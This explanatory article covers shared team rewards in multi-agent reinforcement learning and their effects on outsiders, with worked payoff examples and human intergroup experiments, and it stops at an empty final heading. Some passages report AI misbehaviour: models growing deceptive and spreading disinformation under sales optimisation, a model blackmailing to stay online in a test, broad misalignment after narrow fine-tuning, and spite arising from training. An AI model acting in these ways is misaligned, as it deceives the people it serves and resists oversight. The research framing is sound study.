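# Shared team rewards and the treatment of agents left out of them

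## What is a shared team reward, and who is outside it?

A shared team reward trains several artificial agents to work together by giving them all the same score to learn from, which is the sum or average of what every member earned. Suppose the operator of a fleet of self-driving cars trains them in a traffic simulator and rewards each car for a short average travel time across the fleet. A car that takes a slower street, and so keeps a bridge clear for ten others, gains by doing so because the minutes they save count towards its reward. People driving their own cars over the same bridge are outside the team, so their travel times don't affect any car's reward.

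People outside a shared reward may lose or gain from it. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a city with two routes across a river. A small fleet of automated vehicles that minimised its collective travel time could speed itself up at the human drivers' expense, while a large fleet could shorten everybody's trips. Whenever agents are trained to cooperate by summing a group's rewards, it is similarly uncertain how the training will affect those whose rewards are left out, whether they are a rival team, an unfamiliar agent or a person. An agent might harm them without taking their loss into account, because harming them raises its team's reward, or even when harming them lowers that reward. Evidence that an agent does one of these things is poor evidence that it does another.

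### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or more exactly into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over a whole run of the task. Most methods discount later rewards, so that the return of agent i is

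rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + …

with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. An agent can therefore learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

The standard model for several agents in one world is the Markov game. At each step every agent chooses an action, the current state and the combined actions determine the probability of each possible next state, and each agent i receives its own reward rᵢ. Each agent's behaviour is therefore part of the others' environment. Agents often train by self-play, with or against copies of themselves, sometimes including older ones. Self-play produced superhuman programs for backgammon, Go and chess, as Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) recount in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. An agent trained this way may have met only partners and opponents from the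 same training process by the time it finishes.

Once training ends, the policy normally runs without the reward. A car on the road responds to the traffic it observes and doesn't need to compute the fleet's average. But the reward's omissions still affect how the policy behaves, because the policy learned its behavior from that reward.

### The weight formula

Let rⱼ be the reward that the game itself gives to agent j. A designer can train agent i on a different quantity:

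Rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i's training places on agent j's reward. The weighted rewards on the right make up agent i's welfare sum, and an outsider is any agent or person whose reward has zero or negative weight in that sum. The agents' weights form a square matrix with one row per agent. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents with many such matrices. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere gives the original selfish game. Square blocks of positive weights divide the agents into teams.

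In this example, agents A and B are on one team and C and D are on another. The game gives them rewards of 8, 2, 5 and 1, respectively. The table shows the reward each agent would learn from under five rules.

| Rule | Weights in A's reward, on A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Shared team reward, sum | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
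| Shared team reward, mean | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Whole-population reward, mean | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Team mean minus rivals' mean | ½, ½, −½, −½ | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The whole-population reward, which many papers call the collective return, includes every learning agent. The last rule has negative weights, and its four results add up to zero. It makes the game zero-sum, so one side can gain only what the other loses, even if the original game let both sides do well.

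Weights can also fall between these cases. In a three-agent example from *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023), the first agent learns from 0.6r₁ + 0.2r₂ + 0.2r₃. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) gives each agent one weight for its own reward, one for its team's mean reward and one for the mean reward of the whole system. If agent A put half its weight on its own reward and half on the system's mean, it would learn from ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses a single number, the altruism level. It multiplies the average reward of the other agents by this level and adds the result to the agent's own reward. If all agents have level −1, the game is zero-sum. If all four agents above had level 3, each would receive the full total of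 16.

An agent can be inside one learner's welfare sum and outside another's, so the weights don't have to divide a population into separate groups. Rosseau and colleagues, for example, give every agent a string of artificial genes and set the weight between two agents to the fraction of genes they share. An agent with genes 1100 then puts weight ½ on an agent with 1111 and weight ½ on an agent with 0000, while those two put no weight on each other.

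For a team of fixed size, the sum and the mean rank all possible outcomes in the same order, because the sum is the mean multiplied by the number of members. The sum is a larger number, which can affect how smoothly learning goes. The choice matters more when membership can change. If D, earning 1, joined A and B, their sum would rise from 10 to 11 and their mean would fall from 5 to about 3.7. The choice also matters when a designer mixes the team reward with an individual one. In the team of just A and B, if A receives half its own reward plus half the team sum, its own earnings count twice as much as B's. If the mean replaces the sum, they count three times as much.

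Sharing rules also differ in whether they increase the total reward or only redistribute it. Under the team-sum rule, the four agents learn from a total of 32 points, although the game gave out only 16. If each agent receives the team mean instead, the total stays at 16. Yi and colleagues also keep the total fixed in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by having each agent divide its reward among itself and its neighbours in shares that add up to one.

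### Why designers share rewards

Some tasks produce a single result that cannot sensibly be divided, such as a team's win or loss in a match. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), a paper on debates between language models, uses two learned controllers, one to select the peers in the debate and one to steer behaviour. Both receive the same reward for the accuracy of the final answer, because the answer results from their joint work. The paper describes reward sharing as a standard paradigm in cooperative multi-agent learning that assumes all the agents pursue a single objective. This assumption does not cover agents outside the team.

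Designers also share rewards to solve social dilemmas, which are games where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and where individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give up 2 points of reward so that the other gains 5. A selfish player loses 2 by giving, whatever the other does, so neither gives and both get 0, though each would get 3 if both gave. If a learner's reward also includes the other player's reward with weight w, giving changes the learner's reward by 5w − 2, which is positive when w exceeds 0.4. A shared team sum sets w to 1 and removes the dilemma. Rosseau and colleagues tested this kind of threshold with 64 learning agents, each of which played against all the others. Agents cooperated when the weight exceeded the ratio of the giver's loss to the receiver's gain, as the formula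 predicts, and every agent defected without the weights.

More complex games pose the same problem over many steps. In Clean Up, a common test, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) note in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that agents fail to cooperate in this game when they learn independently from their own rewards. A shared reward also rewards the cleaner when others eat apples, but it makes it harder to tell how much each agent contributed.

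The formula is older than these experiments. Chen and Kempe, in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008), modelled a driver's cost as a combination of the driver's own delay and the delay the driver causes others, allowing for both altruistic and spiteful drivers. The economist Milchtaich likewise represents altruism as a positive weight on the social payoff and spite as a negative one.

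In modern reinforcement learning, large competitive projects, including the video game Dota 2, capture the flag and hide-and-seek, mostly used what Baker calls hard teams, whose members share reward equally. Researchers on social dilemmas tried more flexible arrangements. McKee and colleagues, in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), rewarded agents for approaching a target split between their own reward and the group's. Baker drew new reward-sharing weights for every episode and hid some of them from the agents, so they had to work out from behaviour who was on their side. Willis, Du and colleagues, in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), calculated how much of its own reward each player could keep while still having reason to cooperate.

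### Three kinds of outsider

A rival team is the simplest case of agents left out of a shared reward. The simulator computes the rivals' own reward at every step, but the designer gives it a weight of zero or less in the team's sum. Giving it a positive weight would be technically easy, but might defeat the purpose of a contest.

An unfamiliar agent may also take a place that a teammate held during training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a manufacturer that cannot know whether its self-driving cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles. The test suite, Melting Pot, imitates this by keeping a familiar game and filling some of the places with a background population of agents that the trained ones have never met. The main score is the average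 return of the trained agents, excluding the background players. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the background players' return separately, to catch side effects that harm them but not the agents under test.

This newcomer's position differs from a rival's. If the trained agents learned from a whole-population reward, the reward for the newcomer's place had a positive weight throughout training, and their policy may well include habits of helping whoever occupies it. But the agents would have learned those habits with a partner who behaved in a particular way, so a newcomer who behaves differently may get no benefit from them, or may exploit them.

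A shared reward also leaves out people whose interests the simulator never scores, because they have no rⱼ to multiply. The two-route model of Jamróz and colleagues records how long human drivers spend on the road, but it includes no residents on either route, so no choice of weights could account for the traffic noise they would hear. Even when people do appear in a simulation, the problem returns on deployment because, as Mohamed and colleagues point out, other agents' rewards are rarely available outside simulation. People do not broadcast a number for how well things are going for them, and car makers have no reason to report their vehicles' objectives to one another. Radke and colleagues doubt for a similar reason that purely prosocial agents are possible in populations that mix people with machines from several manufacturers.

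### Indifference, harm for gain and hostility

In the earlier example of four agents with rewards of 8, 2, 5 and 1, A learns from the mean of its own reward and B's. Suppose A could take another action.

If that action leads to 8, 2, 1 and 1, agent C loses 4 but the team still averages 5, so the reward gives A no reason to choose or avoid the action. This is indifference, meaning that the outsider's outcome plays no part in the choice. Indifference can still do damage, because an action that helps the team for unrelated reasons may have an externality, which is a harm or benefit to an outsider that the acting agent's reward does not include. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the extra travel time that self-driving cars cause other drivers by picking the routes that suit themselves,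 whether or not those routes delay anyone else.

Suppose instead that A can take 4 from C and that 3 of it reaches B, for a result of 8, 5, 1 and 1. The team's mean rises to 6.5, so training will favour the action. A whole-population reward would discourage it, because the overall mean drops from 4 to 3.75. This is harm for gain, meaning that the agent chooses the harm because it raises the team's reward. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) gives a theoretical example. A fleet operator that wants as many customers as possible varies its routing from day to day, so that independent drivers cannot predict which road will be congested. Their difficulty makes joining the fleet attractive.

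Finally, A might be able to give up 1 to make C lose 5, which would leave 7, 2, 0 and 1. The team's mean falls to 4.5, so a shared team reward trains A not to do this. An agent that does it anyway shows hostility, a willingness to give up some team reward to make an outsider worse off. Under the rule that subtracts the rivals' mean, however, A's reward would double from 2 to 4. Designers can therefore produce hostility on purpose, and measuring it requires counting only what the team's members themselves earn, without subtracting the rivals' mean. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) rewarded one simulated fleet only for delaying human drivers. The fleet made the drivers' trips about 5% longer and its own about 36% longer.

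Whether an agent is hostile or does harm for gain can depend on the period considered. Jamróz and colleagues suggest that an operator might run a malicious fleet of this sort to drive other vehicles out of part of the road network and control it later. The fleet is hostile if judged on a single day's travel times, but if control of the roads eventually makes up for the lost time, it is doing harm for gain.

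## When does leaving someone out of the sum make harming them pay?

An agent trained on a shared team reward learns to harm an outsider whenever the harm raises the team's total more than anything else it could do, however much the outsider loses. Suppose an action changes the team's total by T and takes D away from an outsider whose reward has weight w in the welfare sum. The action changes the agent's training reward by

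T − wD

and the agent gains from it when the result is positive. If w is zero, only T remains. A team gain of 0.01 is then enough to make a loss of 10,000 to the outsider worthwhile, and a team cost of 0.01 is enough to rule out an action that does nothing except hurt.

Whether the agent harms an outsider also depends on its alternatives. If robbing the outsider would earn the team 1 and trading with them would earn 0.99, the agent robs them. It would trade instead if trading earned 1.01.

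Single learners can show the same pattern when their reward measures only their own success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. A misled buyer's loss affected the reward only if it affected the sale. The figures are consistent with the models having gained by harming others, but they don't establish how much of the extra success the deception caused.

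### Three raids

In this example, a raider and three teammates form a team, and there is one outsider. The raider can carry out one of three kinds of raid or stay at home.

| Action | Raider | Three teammates together | Outsider | Change in raider's own reward | Change in team sum | Change in whole-population sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly raid | −2 | +3 | −10 | −2 | +1 | −9 |
| Provocative raid | +1 | −2 | −10 | +1 | −1 | −11 |
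| Spoiling raid | −1 | 0 | −10 | −1 | −1 | −11 |

In the costly raid, the raider loses 2, each teammate gains 1, and the outsider loses 10. A selfish agent refuses, and so does an agent trained on the whole population's reward, because the outsider loses more than the team gains. An agent trained on the team's summed reward accepts, because the team gains 1 overall. Putting a small weight w on the outsider's reward would prevent this raid. The team-rewarded agent would then gain 1 − 10w, which is negative for any w above 0.1.

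In the provocative raid, the raider gains 1, but the outsider's friends retaliate and two teammates lose 1 each. The selfish agent attacks and the team-rewarded agent refuses. The outsider is safer with the team-rewarded agent, although neither agent's reward includes the outsider's loss. This protection depends entirely on the retaliation, so an outsider with no means to retaliate doesn't have it. The retaliation must also come soon enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, retaliation seven steps later reduces the agent's return by only 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96. This is less than the immediate gain of 1, so the team-rewarded agent would attack.

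The team loses 1 from the spoiling raid and gains nothing. The raid's value to the agent is −1 − 10w, which is positive only if w is below −0.1. On these payoffs, neither selfishness nor loyalty to a team can motivate this raid.

Pooling rewards can therefore raise or lower the harm that outsiders suffer. It raises harm when the proceeds of an attack go to teammates and lowers harm when teammates bear the consequences. Partial pooling can also do either. If the raider puts weight v on each teammate's reward, the provocative raid is worthwhile only when v is below ½ and the costly raid only when v is above ⅔, so a raider with a weight of 0.6 would refuse both.

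### How pooling changes a fight between teams

*Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) models a conflict between two teams of n members. Each member chooses how much effort to put into fighting, and a team's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each member of the winning team receives a prize Q. Selfish members fight little, because the burden of their effort falls on them alone while everyone on the team benefits from it.

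Let each player put weight a on every teammate's payoff and weight −s on every rival's. In equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing effort alone, each player's effort is

x = (Q / 4n) × (1 + a(n − 1) + sn)

With teams of four and a prize of 16, this comes to 1 + 3a + 4s. The table applies it to four reward rules, assuming both teams use the same one. Konrad and Morath consider only cases where s is zero or positive. The last row extends their formula to negative values, which represent concern for rivals.

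| Reward rule | a | s | Effort per player | Expected prize minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Shared team reward | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Team sum minus rivals' sum | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Whole-population reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | 8 |

Sharing rewards within each team makes everyone fight four times as hard, without any hostility. Because both teams do it, the odds stay even and the extra effort is wasted. A designer may still want to share rewards if the rival designer doesn't. In the same model, a team that alone shares its reward wins 80% of the time, and its members earn 10.24 each on average, while their selfish rivals earn 2.56. The rivals' designer can then raise their earnings to 4 by sharing too, but this leaves both teams with less than the 7 they would have earned if neither had shared.

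The effort formula also shows that loyalty and spite can produce the same effort, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching how hard a player fights. A player who puts full weight on teammates and none on rivals chooses an effort of 4, as does a player who puts no weight on teammates and a weight of −0.75 on each rival.

### Why winning play hides the motive

In a constant-sum game, even a kind agent and a hostile one can play identically. Let R_A and R_B be the returns of two teams, with R_A + R_B = k whatever the players do. An agent on team A that puts weight w on the other team's return maximises

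R_A + wR_B = R_A + w(k − R_A) = (1 − w)R_A + wk

The term wk is fixed, so it does not affect the choice of policy. If w is below 1, then 1 − w is positive, and any policy that maximizes R_A also maximizes the whole expression. A hostile agent with weight −1, an indifferent one with weight 0 and a fairly kind one with weight 0.9 therefore have the same best policies against any given opponent. At a weight of 1 every policy is equally good, and above 1 the agent would try to lose.

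Suppose the two teams' returns always add up to 10, and team A gets 7 from an all-out attack but 4 from gentler play. For an agent on team A that gives the rivals' return a weight of w, the attack is better by 3(1 − w). That is 6 for the hostile agent (w = −1), 3 for the indifferent one (w = 0) and 0.3 for the kind one (w = 0.9). All three attack, because even the kind one values its own team's points slightly more than the rivals' points.

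The proof concerns best policies, but real learners make mistakes. They are more likely to miss a margin of 0.3 than a margin of 6, so the kind agent might play more erratically. Poor training can also cause erratic play. Villin and Dimitrakakis use a model in which agents choose better actions more often but not always, and a number β sets how consistently they do so. In a two-team constant-sum game, behaviour depends only on the product β(1 − w). An agent with weight 0.5 and β = 2 behaves exactly like an indifferent agent with β = 1, so an observer who doesn't know β cannot infer the weight from behaviour.

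With a third team, an agent's choices can reveal that it is rewarded for harming a rival. Suppose three teams' returns always add up to the same number, and team A can give up 1 so that team B loses 5 and team C gains 6. An agent on team A that is indifferent to the other teams refuses. An agent with weight −1 on B and 0 on C accepts, because its reward rises by 4. But if the agent weights both rivals equally, the two-team proof still applies, and its choices don't reveal the motive.

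Drone racing comes close to the two-team case. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) trained drones in head-to-head races with sparse rewards for competitive success. The drones learned to block their opponents, and in one race a blocked drone hit the frame of a gate. The trained policy flew much more cautiously when its opponent had already crashed, since the remaining rewards were then guaranteed. The blocking is consistent with harming an opponent for gain. The caution is not evidence against hostility, though, because a crashed drone had no more rewards to lose.

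### Choices that reveal the weight

The motives separate once the total can change. Suppose team A can choose among three ways of dealing with team B:

| Option | Team A | Team B | Value if w = −1 | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 5 | 9 | −4 | 5 | **13.1** |
| Compete | 6 | 4 | 2 | **6** | 9.6 |
| Spoil | 5 | 0 | **5** | 5 | 5 |

The hostile agent now spoils, the indifferent one competes and the kind one helps. Helping beats competing when the weight w is above 0.2, and spoiling beats competing when w is below −0.25, so an agent that competes has a weight between those values. Changing how much reward the agent must give up to help or spoil would narrow the range. An agent that gives up c of its own reward to make an outsider lose D, and gains nothing else, must have a weight below −c/D.

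Harm is stronger evidence of hostility when the agent loses points by causing it, because an indifferent agent might do harm by chance if it loses nothing. *neuralFOMO* (2025), which tests language models for envy, includes a game where harming the opponent lowers a model's own score. Qwen-3-30B began by cooperating, then switched to an option that gave up four of its own points to lower the opponent's score. The switch was hostile judged on that round's points alone, but it followed an aggressive move by the opponent, so it may have been retaliation that would benefit the model later by discouraging another such move.

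Changing an agent's companions can help as well. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can recover altruism levels exactly by watching every agent in two groups whose behaviour differs enough. They tested their method in a simulated kitchen where two of three cooks worked at a time. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in the estimated altruism was 0.076 with data from a single pair and 0.008 with data from all three pairs. But the method assumes that each cook cares equally about everyone, so it would need changes to measure separate weights for teammates and outsiders.

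### How training might produce spite

The weights discussed so far are those in the training reward, but a trained system may end up pursuing something else that happened to score well in training, which researchers call its inner objective. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) consider how an inner objective could become spiteful even if no designer wanted it to. They define an agent as spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences in at least some conditions. The spite may be general, or limited to a particular group or to those who have wronged the agent.

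Spite of this kind would make conflict more likely, because a spiteful agent counts part of the damage to its opponent as a benefit. The essay describes four ways training might favour it. An agent might learn spite as a proxy for success in contests where hurting others raises its score. Opponents might give way to an agent they expect to keep fighting however much it loses. A model might also learn spite from human examples, or acquire it because something else it learned generalised badly.

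#### Spite as a stand-in for winning

Constant-sum team games are the clearest case of the stand-in mechanism. In these games, an agent that wants its rivals to do badly scores exactly as well as one that wants its own team to do well, so training can't correct the difference. In a mixed-motive game, a shared team reward does penalise spite when it lowers the team's reward, provided such cases come up in training.

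Selecting agents by rank can give them a reason to harm each other even when the game itself isn't constant-sum. Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Players in a tournament occasionally get a chance to make an opponent lose 100 points, secretly and without losing anything themselves. A player rewarded in proportion to their own points has no reason to take it, but a player rewarded by rank does, because the opponent might drop below them, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

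The same applies to teams. Suppose a developer trains N teams and keeps whichever has the largest lead over the average of the others. This puts a weight of −1/(N − 1) on each rival team. The spoiling raid is worthwhile when the weight is below −0.1, which happens only in a league of ten teams or fewer. With two teams, the weight is −1 and the contest is zero-sum. Oesterheld points out that a large league doesn't always remove the incentive, since two leading contenders who recognise each other may be competing just with each other for the prize. Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two pools, having each entrant play only against the other pool, and ranking entrants within their own pool. Nobody then gains rank by hurting an opponent, but each entrant meets only about half as many opponents, which makes the results less informative.

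Konrad and Morath studied a form of selection in which individuals, rather than teams, survive by earning more than the average of everyone else, including their teammates. With teams of four and a prize of 16, this selection leads to an effort of about 1.14 per player, compared with 1 for selfish players. Any combination of loyalty and spite that produces this effort is equally stable. The weight on each teammate is at most 1/21, reached when there is no spite, and the weight against each rival is at most 1/28, reached when there is no loyalty. Both limits approach zero as teams grow. A shared team reward already raises effort to 4, so this kind of selection would not favor adding spite to it.

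#### Spite as a threat

Spite can also benefit an agent because of how others respond to it. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton discuss a game in which two players each choose a level of activity that may hurt or help the other. In one version, a player who chooses x while the other chooses y earns x(12 − x − y). Two selfish players each choose 4 and earn 16.

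Suppose one player puts weight −⅓ on the other's earnings, and the other, who is selfish and cares only about their own earnings, knows it. The spiteful player chooses 4.8 and earns 17.28. The selfish player does best by cutting back to 3.6, and earns 12.96. The selfish player would do better by becoming spiteful too, but then both would earn only 13.5. In earlier work, Possajennikov found that −⅓ is the stable weight in this version of the game. When the players' activities help each other, the stable weight is positive.

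This mechanism could operate under an ordinary shared team reward. Although the designer puts no weight on the rivals, a team with a reputation for spite earns more reward because its rivals back down. The mechanism cannot operate in a two-team constant-sum game, because a hostile team plays the same way as an indifferent one there, so its rivals have no new reason to yield.

The mechanism also works only if rivals know the team's preferences or learn to respond to them, as opponents in self-play might. Spite may not be necessary. In the example, a player whom the other knew to be committed to choosing 6 would earn 18. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that once such fixed commitments are possible, spiteful preferences are no longer the only stable result. If complicated strategies are penalised, a simple fixed action has the advantage in a single game, and it is the action selfish players would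 choose anyway. Spite or altruism can become stable again when agents play many different games and learning a separate rule for each would be too complicated. A general-purpose agent is closer to that situation than a program trained for one game.

#### Spite from people or from poor generalisation

A system that imitates people could learn spite under any reward rule. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) estimated how much weight people placed on an anonymous stranger's payoff and found that a third placed negative weight on it, well above the rates in earlier studies. Some participants may have been acting strategically, since punishing a stranger can benefit the punisher if the two expect to meet again.

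Fiction may be another source of spite. Ars Technica (2026) reported in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* that Anthropic had traced its Opus 4 model's use of blackmail in a test mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil. However, the model used blackmail to stay online, which is harm for gain rather than spite. If a model picked up spite from text, later training on a shared team reward would discourage it where it lowered the team's reward, but not in constant-sum play.

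Spite might also arise when agents apply what they learned in training too broadly. Willison (2025) quotes a summary of research by Betley and colleagues in which language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved. Narrow training can evidently change behaviour far outside the original task, although that experiment didn't involve training teams to compete.

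Macé and colleagues give an example that applies more directly to groups. Suppose agents cooperate in training because each would punish any betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone, the punishment never happens, and the harm it would do never shows up in training. A team could keep an excessive threat against outsiders for the same reason, and carry it out when it later met a stranger who didn't know the rules.

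### Objections to the account

None of this shows that competitive training produces spite. The constant-sum result shows only that such training would fail to remove it, and an agent that simply wants its own team to score fits the same training just as well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also suggests that selection on relative performance could favour spiteful tendencies, but it lists as largely unanswered whether agents rewarded that way are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. Macé and colleagues note that a general wish to seriously harm others is rare in people, who have competed with one another throughout their history. They consider hostility towards outside groups more widespread, and suggest that training agents in groups with scarce resources, or selecting groups by relative success, might produce similar hostility.

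Macé and colleagues are also unsure whether developers could do much about spite. If early habits in training become lasting goals, preventing spite means predicting both which habits will form and what goals they will become. If early habits don't matter, the result depends on the training objective and on which solutions neural networks tend to find. Reducing spite could even put a system at a disadvantage, since other agents might offer it worse deals if they think it is unwilling to fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may never learn how spiteful the system is.

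Spite is also hard to distinguish from useful punishment, which agents may need to discourage attacks. OpenAI faces a similar difficulty in its research on models that seek a grader's approval, where its definition covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other goal. A partial test for punishment is a final round against an opponent the agent will never meet again, with nobody else watching. An agent that punishes only to deter has no reason to give up reward to punish in that round, but a vengeful agent still does.

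## How can loyalty to a team be told apart from a wish to harm others?

An experimenter can separate loyalty from hostility by offering people a way to help their team that hurts nobody, then seeing whether they still choose to hurt someone. Ordinary contests between two teams don't offer that option. When the total score is fixed, every point for one side is a point lost to the other, so good play looks the same whatever the motive. Social psychologists faced the same problem when trying to explain why people make sacrifices for their side in a conflict, and they designed games to separate the two motives.

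### The intergroup prisoner's dilemma

Gary Bornstein's intergroup prisoner's dilemma models a conflict in which anyone who helps their own group also hurts another group. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) uses a version with two groups of three people. Each player has €40 and can keep it or put it into a pool. The pool pays €20 to every member of the player's own group, including the player, and takes €20 from every member of the other group.

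Suppose two members of group X contribute and everybody else keeps their money. The two contributors end up with €40 each, just as if nobody had contributed. Their free-riding teammate ends up with €80, and the members of group Y end up with nothing. If two members of Y also contribute, the four contributors end up with nothing and the two free-riders end up with €40 each.

A player always earns €20 more by keeping the money, but the player's group earns €20 more in total if the player contributes. Each contribution reduces the six players' combined earnings by €40, so the best outcome for everyone is for nobody to contribute, as Goren and Bornstein point out. An agent trained on its own reward or on a whole-population reward would therefore keep the money, and one trained on a shared team reward would contribute.

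A contribution doesn't reveal its motive, however. If a player puts weight v on each teammate's payoff and weight w on each rival's, contributing is better than keeping by

40v − 60w − 20

A loyal player with v = 0.75 and w = 0 gains 10 by contributing, and so does a player with no loyalty and a weight of −0.5 on each rival.

### Adding a harmless way to help

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-group love” and “out-group hate” as motives for individual participation*, added a second pool that pays the player's own group just as much but takes nothing from the other group. With the payoffs above, the harmless pool beats keeping by 40v − 20. The harmful pool is therefore better than the harmless one by −60w, which doesn't depend on loyalty to teammates. A player who wants the rivals to lose should use the harmful pool, and a player who cares about them even slightly should use the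 harmless one.

In the original game, which has no harmless pool, players put about 30% of their money into the harmful pool. When a harmless pool was added, that share fell to about 6%, and total giving went up. Letting group members talk before they played raised giving to the harmless pool but not to the harmful one. Discussion had less consistent effects in the original game. When Goren and Bornstein had groups play it repeatedly, discussion raised contributions overall, but in some cases the players stopped contributing altogether, which left both sides better off.

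Past conflict had little effect on groups' preference for the harmless pool. In a later experiment that Weisel and Böhm describe, groups first played several rounds with only the harmful pool, and they still preferred the harmless one once they had it.

An indifferent player (w = 0) gains equally from both pools and might use either, so a single contribution to the harmful pool is weak evidence of hostility. But if most players had been indifferent, the two pools should have received similar amounts. The harmful pool received only a small share of the contributions, which suggests that most players were avoiding harm.

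### When people do harm the other group

The groups in these early experiments were artificial, and their members had no reason to dislike each other. Weisel and Böhm instead recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, each of whom played once. With both pools available, 23% chose the harmful one. Fans used it about as often against supporters of their own club as against supporters of its worst enemy, so hatred of a rival doesn't explain the figure well. Some of these fans may not have cared which pool they used.

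Rivalry had a large effect when fans could hurt the other group by withholding help. In this version, one pool paid only the player's own group, while the other paid both groups at no extra cost to the player. Overall, 35% of fans kept the benefit within their own group, but 60% did so when they faced a fierce rival.

Weisel and Böhm then ran the same games with 1,550 students who supported German political parties. Rivalry between mainstream parties again made little difference to active harm. But when the students faced supporters of the far-right NPD, whom they saw as morally opposed to them, about half of those who contributed chose the harmful pool. When contributors could have helped the NPD supporters for free, 85% declined.

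Moral disagreement alone may not produce such hostility. The NPD's opponents also had a history with the party, so *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* (2023) created new groups in the laboratory around people's moral beliefs. Across three studies, these groups were no more hostile to outsiders than other groups. Recent experience may also matter, since people in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* were less inclined to harm the other group after having an opportunity to help it.

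Larger samples confirm that harm is a minority choice. In *Personality Correlates of Out-Group Harm* (Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues, 2024), 891 supporters of the US Democratic Party played against Republicans. On average they kept 44% of their money, gave 37% to the harmless pool and 19% to the harmful one. Among 693 people in arbitrary groups, the harmful pool received 10%. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about callous and spiteful traits gave more to the harmful pool and less to the harmless one. This is evidence against the idea that the most loyal members of a group are also the most hostile, although these scores explained less than 3% of the variation in harm.

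### Paying to hurt

In all these games the harmful pool costs the player and the group no more than the harmless one. Choosing it doesn't show hostility in the strict sense, which requires giving something up. Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, therefore added an option that only destroys. Each player had 30 units per round, for six rounds, and could keep them or put them into three projects:

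| Project | Effect of one unit on the player's own group of three | Effect on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 units, shared equally | none |
| B | 2 units, shared equally | loses 1 unit |
| C | nothing | loses 1 unit |

The other group couldn't retaliate, so nobody needed to harm it in self-defence. The 48 players put in about 9 units for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. Afterwards, 17 of the 33 who had used B said they wanted to harm the other group, and 12 of those 17 also wanted to benefit their own. Only three said they were indifferent between A and B. Of the 18 who had used C, 11 said they did so to harm the other group, and three said they were just trying it out.

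The low figure for C probably understates how hostile the players were. A unit in B does as much damage as a unit in C and also pays the player's group, so even a very hostile player should prefer B. Yokota (2025) and three co-authors avoided this problem by making the purely destructive option do twice as much damage. They gave each of 70 Japanese students a separate 300 yen for each of three pools, so money spent on harm didn't reduce the money available for helping. The students gave about 180 yen to the harmless pool, 95 to the pool that helped their group at the other's expense, and 64 to the purely destructive one. About half gave nothing to the destructive pool. The sample was small, and students who expected more aggression from others tended to be more aggressive, so some of the harm may have been a response to an imagined attack.

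### Does rivalry reduce free-riding?

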